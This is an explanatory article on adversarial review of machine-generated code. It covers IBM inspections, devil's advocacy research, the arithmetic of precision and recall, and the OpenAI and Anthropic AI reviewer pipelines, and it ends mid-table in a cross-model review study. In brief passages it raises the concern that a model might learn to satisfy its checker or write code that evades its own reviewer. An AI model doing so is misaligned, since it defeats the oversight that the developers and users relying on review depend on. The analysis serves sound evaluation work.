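# Adversarial review as a way to audit machine-generated code and other outputs

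## What adversarial review is and how its results are scored

Adversarial review checks a piece of work by giving someone the job of finding grounds to reject it. The work, called the artefact, may be a program, a change to a program, a bug report, a proof, an analysis or an argument. Whoever made the artefact is its author, and whoever looks for grounds to reject it is the reviewer. Some procedures add a critic, who judges the review. Any of these roles can go to a person or a language model. An ordinary reviewer asks whether the work is good, while an adversarial reviewer presumes that something is wrong and has to identify it. The Catholic Church, several armies and IBM used versions of the method long before language models existed. Programmers now use it on code that models write, often with other models as the reviewers.

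Suppose a library wants to charge two dollars for each day that a book is late, and a programmer or a model writes this:

```python
def late_fee(due, returned):
    return 2 * (returned - due).days
```

The function counts the days from the due date to the return date and doubles the number. For a book returned three days late, it correctly gives 6. For a book returned three days early, it gives −6, which would mean the library owes the borrower money.

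A reviewer told to find faults would try awkward dates, discover the early return and report it. That report is a finding, which is a reviewer's claim that the artefact has one specific fault. Anyone who doubts it can run the function with the same dates.

Red-team critique challenges the reasoning and assumptions in a written analysis or plan, so it would examine the library's rule more than the code. A reviewer might raise questions that running tests can't settle, such as whether the fee keeps running on days when the library is shut, and whether anyone intended a borrower who loses a 15-dollar book and says nothing for a year to owe 730 dollars.

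Cross-examination tests a claim by questioning whoever made it and looking for answers that conflict. The examiner might ask the author whether the fee can ever be negative and, if the author says no, ask what the function returns for a book brought back three days early. If the author works it out and answers −6, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The examiner can find this conflict without having read the code.

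An audit produces a statement that outsiders can rely on, such as that no more than 2% of the 400 functions in the library's software are faulty. But a reviewer can find the fault in `late_fee` without showing whether the other 399 functions are faulty.

In AI, "red teaming" usually means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives the working definition "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems". A team doing this to the model that wrote `late_fee` would try different requests until one made the model produce something harmful or broken. The team would learn something about the model, whereas a review tells you about one function. A model that has passed months of red-teaming can still write a function that doesn't handle early returns. Red-team critique keeps the older sense of the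 term, which is challenging a project's assumptions from its conception. Majumdar and colleagues think the field has narrowed the term too far from that sense.

### Inspections at IBM

Michael Fagan developed a formal version of adversarial review for software at IBM. His 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a meeting of four people: the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who ran the meeting. Beforehand, they studied the material and lists of the kinds of error found in recent inspections. At a design inspection, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the team listened for errors. The moderator noted each error's type and severity, and the team moved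 on.

Fagan did not assign anyone to act as an adversary in inspection meetings, but he allowed teams only to find errors there, not to look for solutions. He limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and he had the moderator check the repairs afterwards. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Managers were never to use the results to appraise programmers.

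Fagan defined an inspection's "error detection efficiency" as the errors it finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Before machine testing began on one systems-programming project, inspectors had found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, inspectors of a 4,439-statement COBOL program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing revealed another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use revealed none, so the inspectors' share was 82%.

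Nobody knows that second number, though. In practice it is the number of errors eventually found, so an error that goes undetected through testing and six months of use isn't counted, which makes the inspection look more effective than it was. Fagan also didn't publish how many findings turned out not to be errors. That may not have mattered much in 1976, because the designer and the coder both took part in the inspection and probably caught mistaken findings quickly.

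Later researchers still used inspections but questioned the need for a meeting. An article in Communications of the ACM cites inspectors who looked for particular classes of error and found more errors than inspectors using Fagan's method. It also cites a 1997 literature survey by Bruce Hungerford, which found that meetings tended to delay projects by an average of two weeks.

### Red teams and devil's advocates

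Appointing someone to argue the opposing case is an old practice. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, traces the devil's advocate to Pope Sixtus V, who created the post in the late sixteenth century to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which, according to Majumdar and colleagues, red pieces stood for the enemy. The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli* dates the term "red team" to Cold War exercises that set a red enemy against blue friendly forces.

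By 2003 Americans were using "red team" for more than people who play the adversary. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards. One example is a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld that reviewed the same missile-threat data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The board's chairman called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the surrounding bureaucracy. Others were so removed from decisions, or had so little contact with the people whose plans they were attacking, that they became just another outside critic.

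US intelligence tried and failed to make devil's advocate a permanent role. After its analysts failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an "automatic challenge" to any consensus. In January 1974 a staff member played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. By November, as Marchio recounts, Colby's staff had interviewed senior managers and found most of them against the idea. Some objected that the role pushes a person towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One officer asked what policymakers should do with the advocate's position when nobody had any basis for thinking it correct. The proposal lapsed, although the CIA set up a unit named the Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001.

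Psychologists have tested the complaint about role-play. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, also report that groups with an advocate outperformed groups under an "expert" approach, in which staff experts analyse the problem and propose a decision. The expert approach is a weak baseline, since it assigns nobody to oppose anything.

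Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that she believed came from other participants, but that the experimenters had written in advance. She learned that two of the others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups another person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was B's own opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were word for word the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

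*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison the advocate mainly led people to strengthen the view they already held. The new experiment varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched or contradicted the assigned role, and it measured the number and quality of the group's solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, even the one known to believe the assigned position, so announcing that someone is playing a part seems by itself to make dissent less effective. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot argue with someone who is pretending.

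Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and similarly found that real disagreement among the members curbed this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to code review. The experimenters measured how people thought, searched and solved problems in a group, not how many faults they found in a piece of work. A reviewer's sincerity doesn't affect whether `late_fee` returns −6. Sincerity should matter more in a red-team critique of the fee rule, which achieves nothing unless the library's managers reconsider the rule. A language model told to find faults resembles the appointed advocate, but none of these experiments included a language model.

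### Counting the errors of a reviewer

A reviewer can err by calling a correct artefact faulty (a false rejection) or by passing a faulty one (a false acceptance). Distinguishing these errors from sound verdicts requires an oracle, a check independent of the reviewers' opinions that settles whether a finding is true. A test run is an oracle for the −6. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, is an oracle for whether the proof holds.

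Precision is the share of findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. Fagan's efficiency figure measures recall. Neither measure is much use alone, since a reviewer who flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision.

Precision depends on the reviewer and also on the pile of work under review. Let p be the share of artefacts that are faulty, d the detection rate (the chance that the reviewer rejects a faulty artefact) and f the false-rejection rate (the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct one). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each rejection rests on one finding, and that when the artefact is faulty the finding names the actual fault. Out of N artefacts, pN are faulty, and the reviewer rejects pdN of them. The other (1 − p)N are correct, and the reviewer rejects (1 − p)fN of those. Divide the deserved rejections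 by all rejections, and N cancels:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Take an invented reviewer with d = 90% and f = 5%, and two invented batches of 10,000 functions.

| | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Faulty functions rejected | 900 | 90 |
| Correct functions | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct functions rejected | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the second has far fewer faults to find and slightly more correct functions to flag by mistake, so about 85% of the findings there are wrong. Because of this base-rate effect, a reviewer's precision falls as the author gets better.

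When faults are rare, raising the detection rate does little to improve precision. If 1% of functions are faulty and a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, its precision is only 17% even if it catches every fault. Lowering the false-rejection rate, f, helps much more. Cutting f from 5% to 0.5%, with detection left at 90%, raises precision to about 65%. Researchers have measured f for current language models by giving them correct programs to judge.

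The formula also applies to repeating a review until nobody reports a fault. Suppose the first batch's author repairs all 900 real faults and breaks nothing. A hundred of the 10,000 functions are still faulty, as in the second column. A second pass at the same error rates produces 90 real findings and 495 false ones. In practice it would probably find fewer than 90 real faults, because reviewers tend to be wrong about the same things (their errors are correlated), and faults that survived one pass may well survive the next. A false finding can also lead the author to edit correct code and cause a regression, in which a correct artefact becomes faulty because of the review.

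### When a review can serve as an audit

Someone who commissions an audit wants to know p, and a review supplies only the share of artefacts that the reviewer rejected. Call that share r. It mixes deserved and undeserved rejections, r = pd + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the second batch the reviewer rejected 585 of 10,000 functions, so r is 5.85%. This is almost six times the true share of faulty functions. With d = 90% and f = 5%, the formula gives the correct share, 1%. But if the auditor knows only that f is between 3% and 6%, the same 585 rejections are consistent with anywhere from 0 to about 330 faulty functions. The list of findings is still useful, since the author can check each one and repair the real faults, but it cannot support a statement about the whole batch.

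Fagan made this kind of inference himself. He wrote that if an inspection catches 50% of errors and has found ten in a module, an estimated ten remain. This estimate is valid only if the 50% figure is right and all ten findings are real errors.

Readers can't interpret a clean report unless they know how often the reviewer catches real faults. At the Council on Foreign Relations launch of his book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko described US government testers who had tried to carry fake guns and explosives through airport screening and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' detection rate was therefore about 4%, so finding nothing at such a checkpoint is almost no evidence that passengers are carrying nothing dangerous. The testers could calculate the rate because they had planted the contraband themselves. Auditors can test a code reviewer the same way, by planting known faults to measure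 the detection rate, d, and including functions that an oracle has shown to be correct to measure the false-alarm rate, f.

Reviewers seldom have a reliable way to check whether an argument or forecast is correct, and organisations that review them have mostly not measured how often their reviews are right. RAND, the American research organisation, found that US intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured analytic techniques, which include devil's advocacy and red teams, but had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improved the analysis.

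## Review of every code change at OpenAI and Anthropic

Programmers on a team usually submit a change as a pull request, which somebody checks before the change joins the main code. A language model now reviews every pull request in OpenAI's own repositories. On the Anthropic team that builds the programming agent Claude Code, the model Claude writes about 90% of the code and also reviews it, and some changes merge without a person's approval. Both companies sell their automated reviewers and have published figures on them.

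### CriticGPT

OpenAI built an earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, to help paid contractors find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on these contractors' ratings of its answers, steering it towards answers they would rate highly. A contractor who misses a bug therefore rewards the model for writing it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how CriticGPT was trained from a model in the GPT-4 family. It read a question and the program ChatGPT had written in reply, then commented on the lines it flagged as faulty.

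To train CriticGPT, the team paid contractors to create programs with known bugs. Each contractor edited a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, then wrote a review comment as if they had caught it. The contractor was also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, which is much easier for someone who already knows the bug. The team trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Critics trained without the planted bugs did far worse. The team suspects this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to judge them by.

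For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same kind of code by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and spent about 50 minutes on each one. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The 63% figure covers only bugs that a contractor had already caught, so it doesn't measure how well CriticGPT did on bugs that contractors miss.

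The models also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote fewer comments. A longer list of comments is more likely to include both the real bug and false ones. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and deleted what looked wrong, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

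The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a contractor who read the objection found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second contractors who had no critique to read marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was pointing people to real problems, although about three quarters of its objections did not lead them to a serious problem.

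CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not look at other files. Its developers reported that its absolute rate of false and trivial complaints was still quite high.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its programming model. Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. The Codex reviewer can open any file in the repository and run the code.

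This matters because a change can be correct in itself and still break something elsewhere. Suppose a programmer changes the library's `late_fee` function to return cents instead of dollars. Nothing in the diff looks wrong, but a billing page in another file now charges borrowers a hundred times too much. OpenAI had people judge reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 raised many important issues but also many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

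Such a reviewer still has more suspicions than it should post. Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for precision, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the expected benefit of each posted finding to exceed its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is what the bug would cost if it got through, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong finding does. A finding is worth posting if the value is above zero. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), that happens when

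P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking the finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should post the finding if it is more than 30/80, or 37.5%, sure. At 50% confidence, posting saves the team 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average, and at 25% it loses them 10 minutes. If the bug would take ten hours to deal with, the threshold drops to about 5%. For a typo that would take five minutes, the formula gives 120%, so the reviewer shouldn't post it even when certain. A reviewer that follows this rule can be useful even if many of the severe bugs it reports are false alarms.

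The time needed to verify a finding is easy to underestimate. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments from Codex that seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of digging. If checking takes an hour in the example above, even a finding that is certain to be correct only breaks even. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let users change it with written instructions in the repository.

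In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These response rates don't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may put off fixing a real bug or edit correct code to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. They also don't cover the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment, some of which presumably had faults too.

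OpenAI also tested how much reasoning a review needs. It collected bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then gave the newer reviewer different budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text in which a model reasons and writes. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that Codex had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs. The share of bugs it found fell as the budget shrank, and fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. A bigger budget mostly helped it judge how likely a finding was to be right and raise fewer false alarms.

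Trębacz and colleagues argue that reviewing can take less effort than writing because finding a correct change often requires a broad search, while a single counterexample is enough to refute a bad one. For example, the case of a borrower who returns a book early refutes `late_fee`. The experiment supports this argument for the kinds of bugs that review models already find. It could not count bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed, and if the newer reviewer used its extra budget to find something new, the experiment could not show whether that finding was correct.

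OpenAI trains Codex against a different reviewer from the one it ships. During training, automated checks grade the code that Codex writes, and they are meant mainly to catch as many mistakes as possible. No programmer has to read their false alarms, so both terms on the right-hand side of the posting rule are smaller, and less confidence is required to flag a possible mistake. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer the programmer's intent from an incomplete description.

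Another reason to keep code generation and review separate is that a model trained against a checker may learn to satisfy it. Trębacz and colleagues worry that Codex would then write overcautious or stylised code, which would make the later review worse. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer as a separate task, but on the same underlying model.

### One change to Claude Code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a series of checks that the team at Anthropic runs on each change. The aim is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without increasing incidents or reverts (changes undone after merging). Suppose `late_fee` were part of Claude Code and an engineer asked Claude to stop the function from returning negative fees.

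Claude edits the function, then runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that checks for common mistakes. Before the pull request is opened, a second agent reviews the diff in a new session that doesn't include the first agent's reasoning, so it can't be swayed by that agent's justifications.

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends several kinds of test for this stage. In a property test, someone writes a rule that should always hold, such as "the fee is never negative", and a software library generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. The original `late_fee` would fail almost at once. This helps because the code's author doesn't choose the inputs, and an author who forgot that people return books early would probably forget to test for it too.

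Once the engineer opens the pull request, automated tests run again on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also search for bugs in parallel. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes the commercial version, in which each agent looks for a different class of problem and a further step checks the candidates against the code's behavior. On the Claude Code team, verifiers vote on each finding, and the reviewer posts those that pass in order of severity. A separate pass looks for security flaws. An open finding from either review blocks the merge, whereas in the commercial product findings block a merge only if the customer sets that up.

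A classifier then estimates the change's risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer who writes as paddo (2026), these parts include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

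The approved change joins a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the main code, because two changes that work separately can fail together. After the merge, the feature is usually behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users on the latest version, and later those on the stable version. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems, and if the new `late_fee` causes any, they can turn off the flag, write another fix or revert the change.

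Reviewers and authors that never tire can keep this going for a long time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. A limit makes sense given the base-rate effect and the risk of regressions. In paddo's own process, which had no limit, reviews kept reporting bugs in one pull request's handling of refunds. Many were real, but paddo suspects that fixes from earlier rounds had introduced some of them.

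The Claude Code team also tests the reviewer. It turns each past incident into a test case and, in paddo's account, drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score. This resembles planting known faults, except that the faults come from real incidents in production.

Anthropic has become more willing to let software approve changes. When it launched Code Review in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) said the product would not approve pull requests, calling that "still a human call". By November, the company was offering policy-based approvals (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*), which are still in beta. A team sets the conditions for merging in its repository settings and, optionally, in a policy file (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

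The same release includes a command, `/ship`, that opens a pull request, has it reviewed, fixes the findings it judges valid and then responds to comments and failed tests for up to seven days. It won't commit changes to the files that hold the reviewer's instructions, so a person has to commit them. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub, the site where many teams host their code, can count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals required. It advises teams that want to keep a human check to require approval from a named owner of the code and to make sure that every owner is a person.

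### How much the figures show

Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests on Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are good results for a team that was cutting back on human reading, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

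It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from review, because there was no control group of similar changes that skipped it. Tests, flags and staged releases were part of the same process, and the kind of change being submitted may also have shifted. If agents made it easy to submit many small, safe changes, the share of changes that were reverted would fall even if the reviewer did nothing.

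The revert rate also misses faults that nobody notices and faults that engineers deal with by turning off a flag or repairing the code in another pull request. Changes merged in late September had only a few weeks to go wrong before Wang's article appeared on 15 October, whereas those from June had months. Wang uses the revert rate, together with incidents, to check that saving review time does not lead to more repairs. That is reasonable, but the revert rate is a weak measure of how many faults the reviewer catches.

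According to figures from the March launch, 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before it used Code Review, and 54% did afterwards. The reviewer reported issues on 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. A review took about 20 minutes and generally cost $15 to $25. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

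That last number would mean a precision above 99% only if every finding that engineers didn't mark as wrong was correct. In the product, engineers can rate each comment with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they don't have to. Suppose a reviewer posts 1,000 findings, and engineers rate 50 of them and mark eight as wrong. Only 0.8% of all the findings were marked wrong, but 16% of the rated ones were. Anthropic's announcement gives the percentage of all findings that were marked wrong, but not the number that engineers rated. OpenAI reports that more than 80% of reactions to Codex's comments were positive, but people who react to a comment may not be typical of those who read it.

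Even a complete set of ratings would contain mistakes. Trębacz said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when it was about code they had not written.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to measuring recall. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The incidents themselves served as the oracle. Engineers and the checks then in use had already missed these bugs, so the reviewer probably catches a larger share of ordinary ones. The analysis doesn't include how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

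With recall at a third, a clean review is only mildly reassuring. If 10% of a team's changes contain a bug of this sort, about 7% of the changes that pass review still do. Trębacz has already seen people at OpenAI start to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, which would suggest that the habit has done little harm so far, but it gives no number.

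Both companies are describing products they want customers to buy, and they chose which figures to release. Some of these are unflattering, including the one-third figure and Codex's lower rate on its own code, which makes the rest somewhat easier to believe. An outsider still can't calculate either reviewer's precision or recall on a typical day's pull requests.

### The same model on both sides

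As paddo points out, the bug-hunting agents, the voting verifiers and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude, which also wrote most of the code. They may all share any blind spot Claude has.

A majority vote among verifiers filters out fewer false findings when their errors are correlated. Suppose three verifiers vote on each finding, and each has a 20% chance of accepting a false one. If their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts about 10% of false findings. If they always make the same mistakes, it accepts 20%, the same as a single verifier, and the money spent on the other two is wasted. Adding verifiers also doesn't help catch bugs that every hunter missed, because verifiers vote only on what hunters report.

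The evidence from paddo is suggestive. When paddo replayed real changes as programming tasks, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini passed them every time. In paddo's logs, other companies' models found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, though about a quarter of all their findings were wrong. The counts are rough by paddo's account, because 12 of the 29 came from one large pull request and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also don't include a second review by Claude for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from reviewing the changes again rather than from using a different model.

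Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI confirm that the same underlying model writes code as Codex and reviews it, and they expect it to improve at both tasks together. In the talk, Trębacz raised the risk that the model might start to write code that gets past its own reviewer. The team found no clean way to measure this, so it compares how often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex's code and on people's code. It concludes that the reviewer remains "similarly effective".

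The 46% and 53% figures give that conclusion only limited support. They count comments that people acted on, and a bug that Codex misses both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment. Codex could miss many such bugs without much effect on either figure. The faster drop in recall on Codex's code at low budgets is some cause for concern, although OpenAI suggests the two kinds of code may simply differ in how hard they are to check.

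According to paddo, Anthropic's account of its process never mentions another company's model. The process relies on other safeguards, such as the fresh context and the tests. Osmani reports that in internal trials on producing structured files, a separate grader that checked Claude's work against a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. That is the best case for one kind of task, but it is some evidence that a separate check helps. Tests are the stronger defence because whether a test fails doesn't depend on which model reads the result. However, tests only cover behaviour that someone thought to specify, and on this team Claude often decides what to specify.

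These results all concern unintentional mistakes, so they do not show how well review would catch flaws that an author was trying to get past it.

Many organisations outside the two companies use the same AI agents to write and review code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. About 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in making the practice look widespread and risky.

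In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it merged, and 74% said that a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. Checking those flags can remove false findings, but it does not catch bugs that the AI reviewer missed. Organisations depend on their manual reviewers to catch those, and 58% of respondents said that developers understood the intent of the AI-written code they reviewed but not every detail. Only 22% said that their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so most of the others would struggle to tell whether their human and AI reviewers were missing much.

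## Claude and Codex reviewing each other's programs

If Claude's reviews share Claude's blind spots, an obvious remedy is to have another company's model do the reviewing. Paddo's logs are only weak evidence that this helps, because they include no second review by Claude for comparison. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the Codex programming tool, wrote solutions to the same problems, and each model then reviewed both its own drafts and the other's.

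The 116 problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems whose hidden tests served as the oracle. All were medium or hard and had appeared after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised a solution. The author wrote a Python program for each problem. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, and was told to look for bugs, missed edge cases and inefficiencies, then return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The reviewer couldn't run any code, and the author couldn't reply.

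| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex's programs improved when either model reviewed them. Claude's programs did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got worse when Codex did. No combination of writer and reviewer did better than Claude without a reviewer.

The evidence that Codex's review did harm is weaker than the evidence that Claude's review helped. Codex's review changed the outcome on 16 of Claude's drafts, 13 of them for the worse. If review were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, or just under 5% after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. For Claude's review of Codex's drafts, the corrected figure is 0.1%. Each arrangement produced one result per problem, and the team excluded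 problems on which any of the six arrangements failed to produce a valid program.

### Fixes and regressions

A reviewer fixes some wrong drafts and breaks some right ones, and the pass rate after review combines these effects. Xiang and colleagues counted both the fixed drafts and the broken ones.

| Author and reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
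| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

Let p be the share of drafts that are right, x the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes (the fix rate), and r the share of right drafts that it breaks (the damage rate). Fixes raise the pass rate by (1 − p)x and regressions lower it by pr, so review helps only if

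(1 − p)x > pr

Codex got 71.6% of its drafts right. Claude fixed 79% of the wrong drafts and broke 6% of the right ones. The fixes raised the share of correct programs by 22.4 percentage points and the new errors lowered it by 4.3, for a net gain of 18.1 points.

Claude's own drafts left much less to fix, since only ten of the 116 were wrong. Codex broke 13 of the 106 correct drafts, so even if it had fixed all ten wrong ones, Claude would have ended up with three fewer passes.

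The condition becomes stricter as the author gets more drafts right. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives x > r × p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026) derives the same rule in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that the multiplier p/(1 − p) rises from 3 when 75% of drafts are right to 19 when 95% are. A reviewer that breaks 4% of right drafts must fix more than 12% of the wrong ones in the first case and more than 76% in the second. Reitich applies this accounting to an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

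Newer models still introduce some errors during review. *SIRIS*, a November 2026 paper, tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation undermine a research recommendation. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices on review and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

A reviewer's damage rate also depends on whose work it reviews. Codex broke 7% of its own correct drafts and 12% of Claude's. One likely reason is that Claude's correct drafts covered harder problems. Working alone, Claude solved 23 more problems than Codex, so at least 23 of the correct programs that Codex reviewed solved problems that Codex had got wrong.

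Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. In one regression, Codex replaced Claude's working method for tracking a running median with a new one that failed the tests. In a more successful review, Codex restored some values missing from a data structure in its own draft and left the rest alone. The team suspects that small repairs tend to help and complete rewrites tend to hurt, but it didn't count the rewrites.

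The instructions may have encouraged rewriting because they covered inefficiencies as well as bugs and required a full program even when nothing was wrong. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene. Letting the reviewer run code would probably help too, because it could compare the new version's outputs with the old one's before replacing anything.

### Correcting a draft or solving the problem again

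A reviewer that returns a whole program may be ignoring the draft and solving the problem itself. Claude failed only ten problems when working alone, so at least 16 of its 26 fixes to Codex's drafts were on problems it had also solved without them.

The pass rates fit this explanation fairly well. They depended much more on the reviewer than on the author. When Claude returned the final program, 90% to 91% passed, compared with 83% to 85% when Codex did. But only 72% of Codex's first attempts passed, so its reviews did more than repeat those attempts. Either having a draft helped, or something about being asked to review did.

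*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated these possibilities on 1,054 LiveCodeBench problems, using smaller models. Google's Gemini Flash Lite wrote the drafts and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reviewed them. In a control condition, GPT-5-mini received the same review prompt, but with the draft replaced by a stub, a few lines of valid Python that did nothing.

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
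| Gemini Flash Lite's drafts | 50.6% |
| GPT-5-mini reviewing those drafts | 83.9% |
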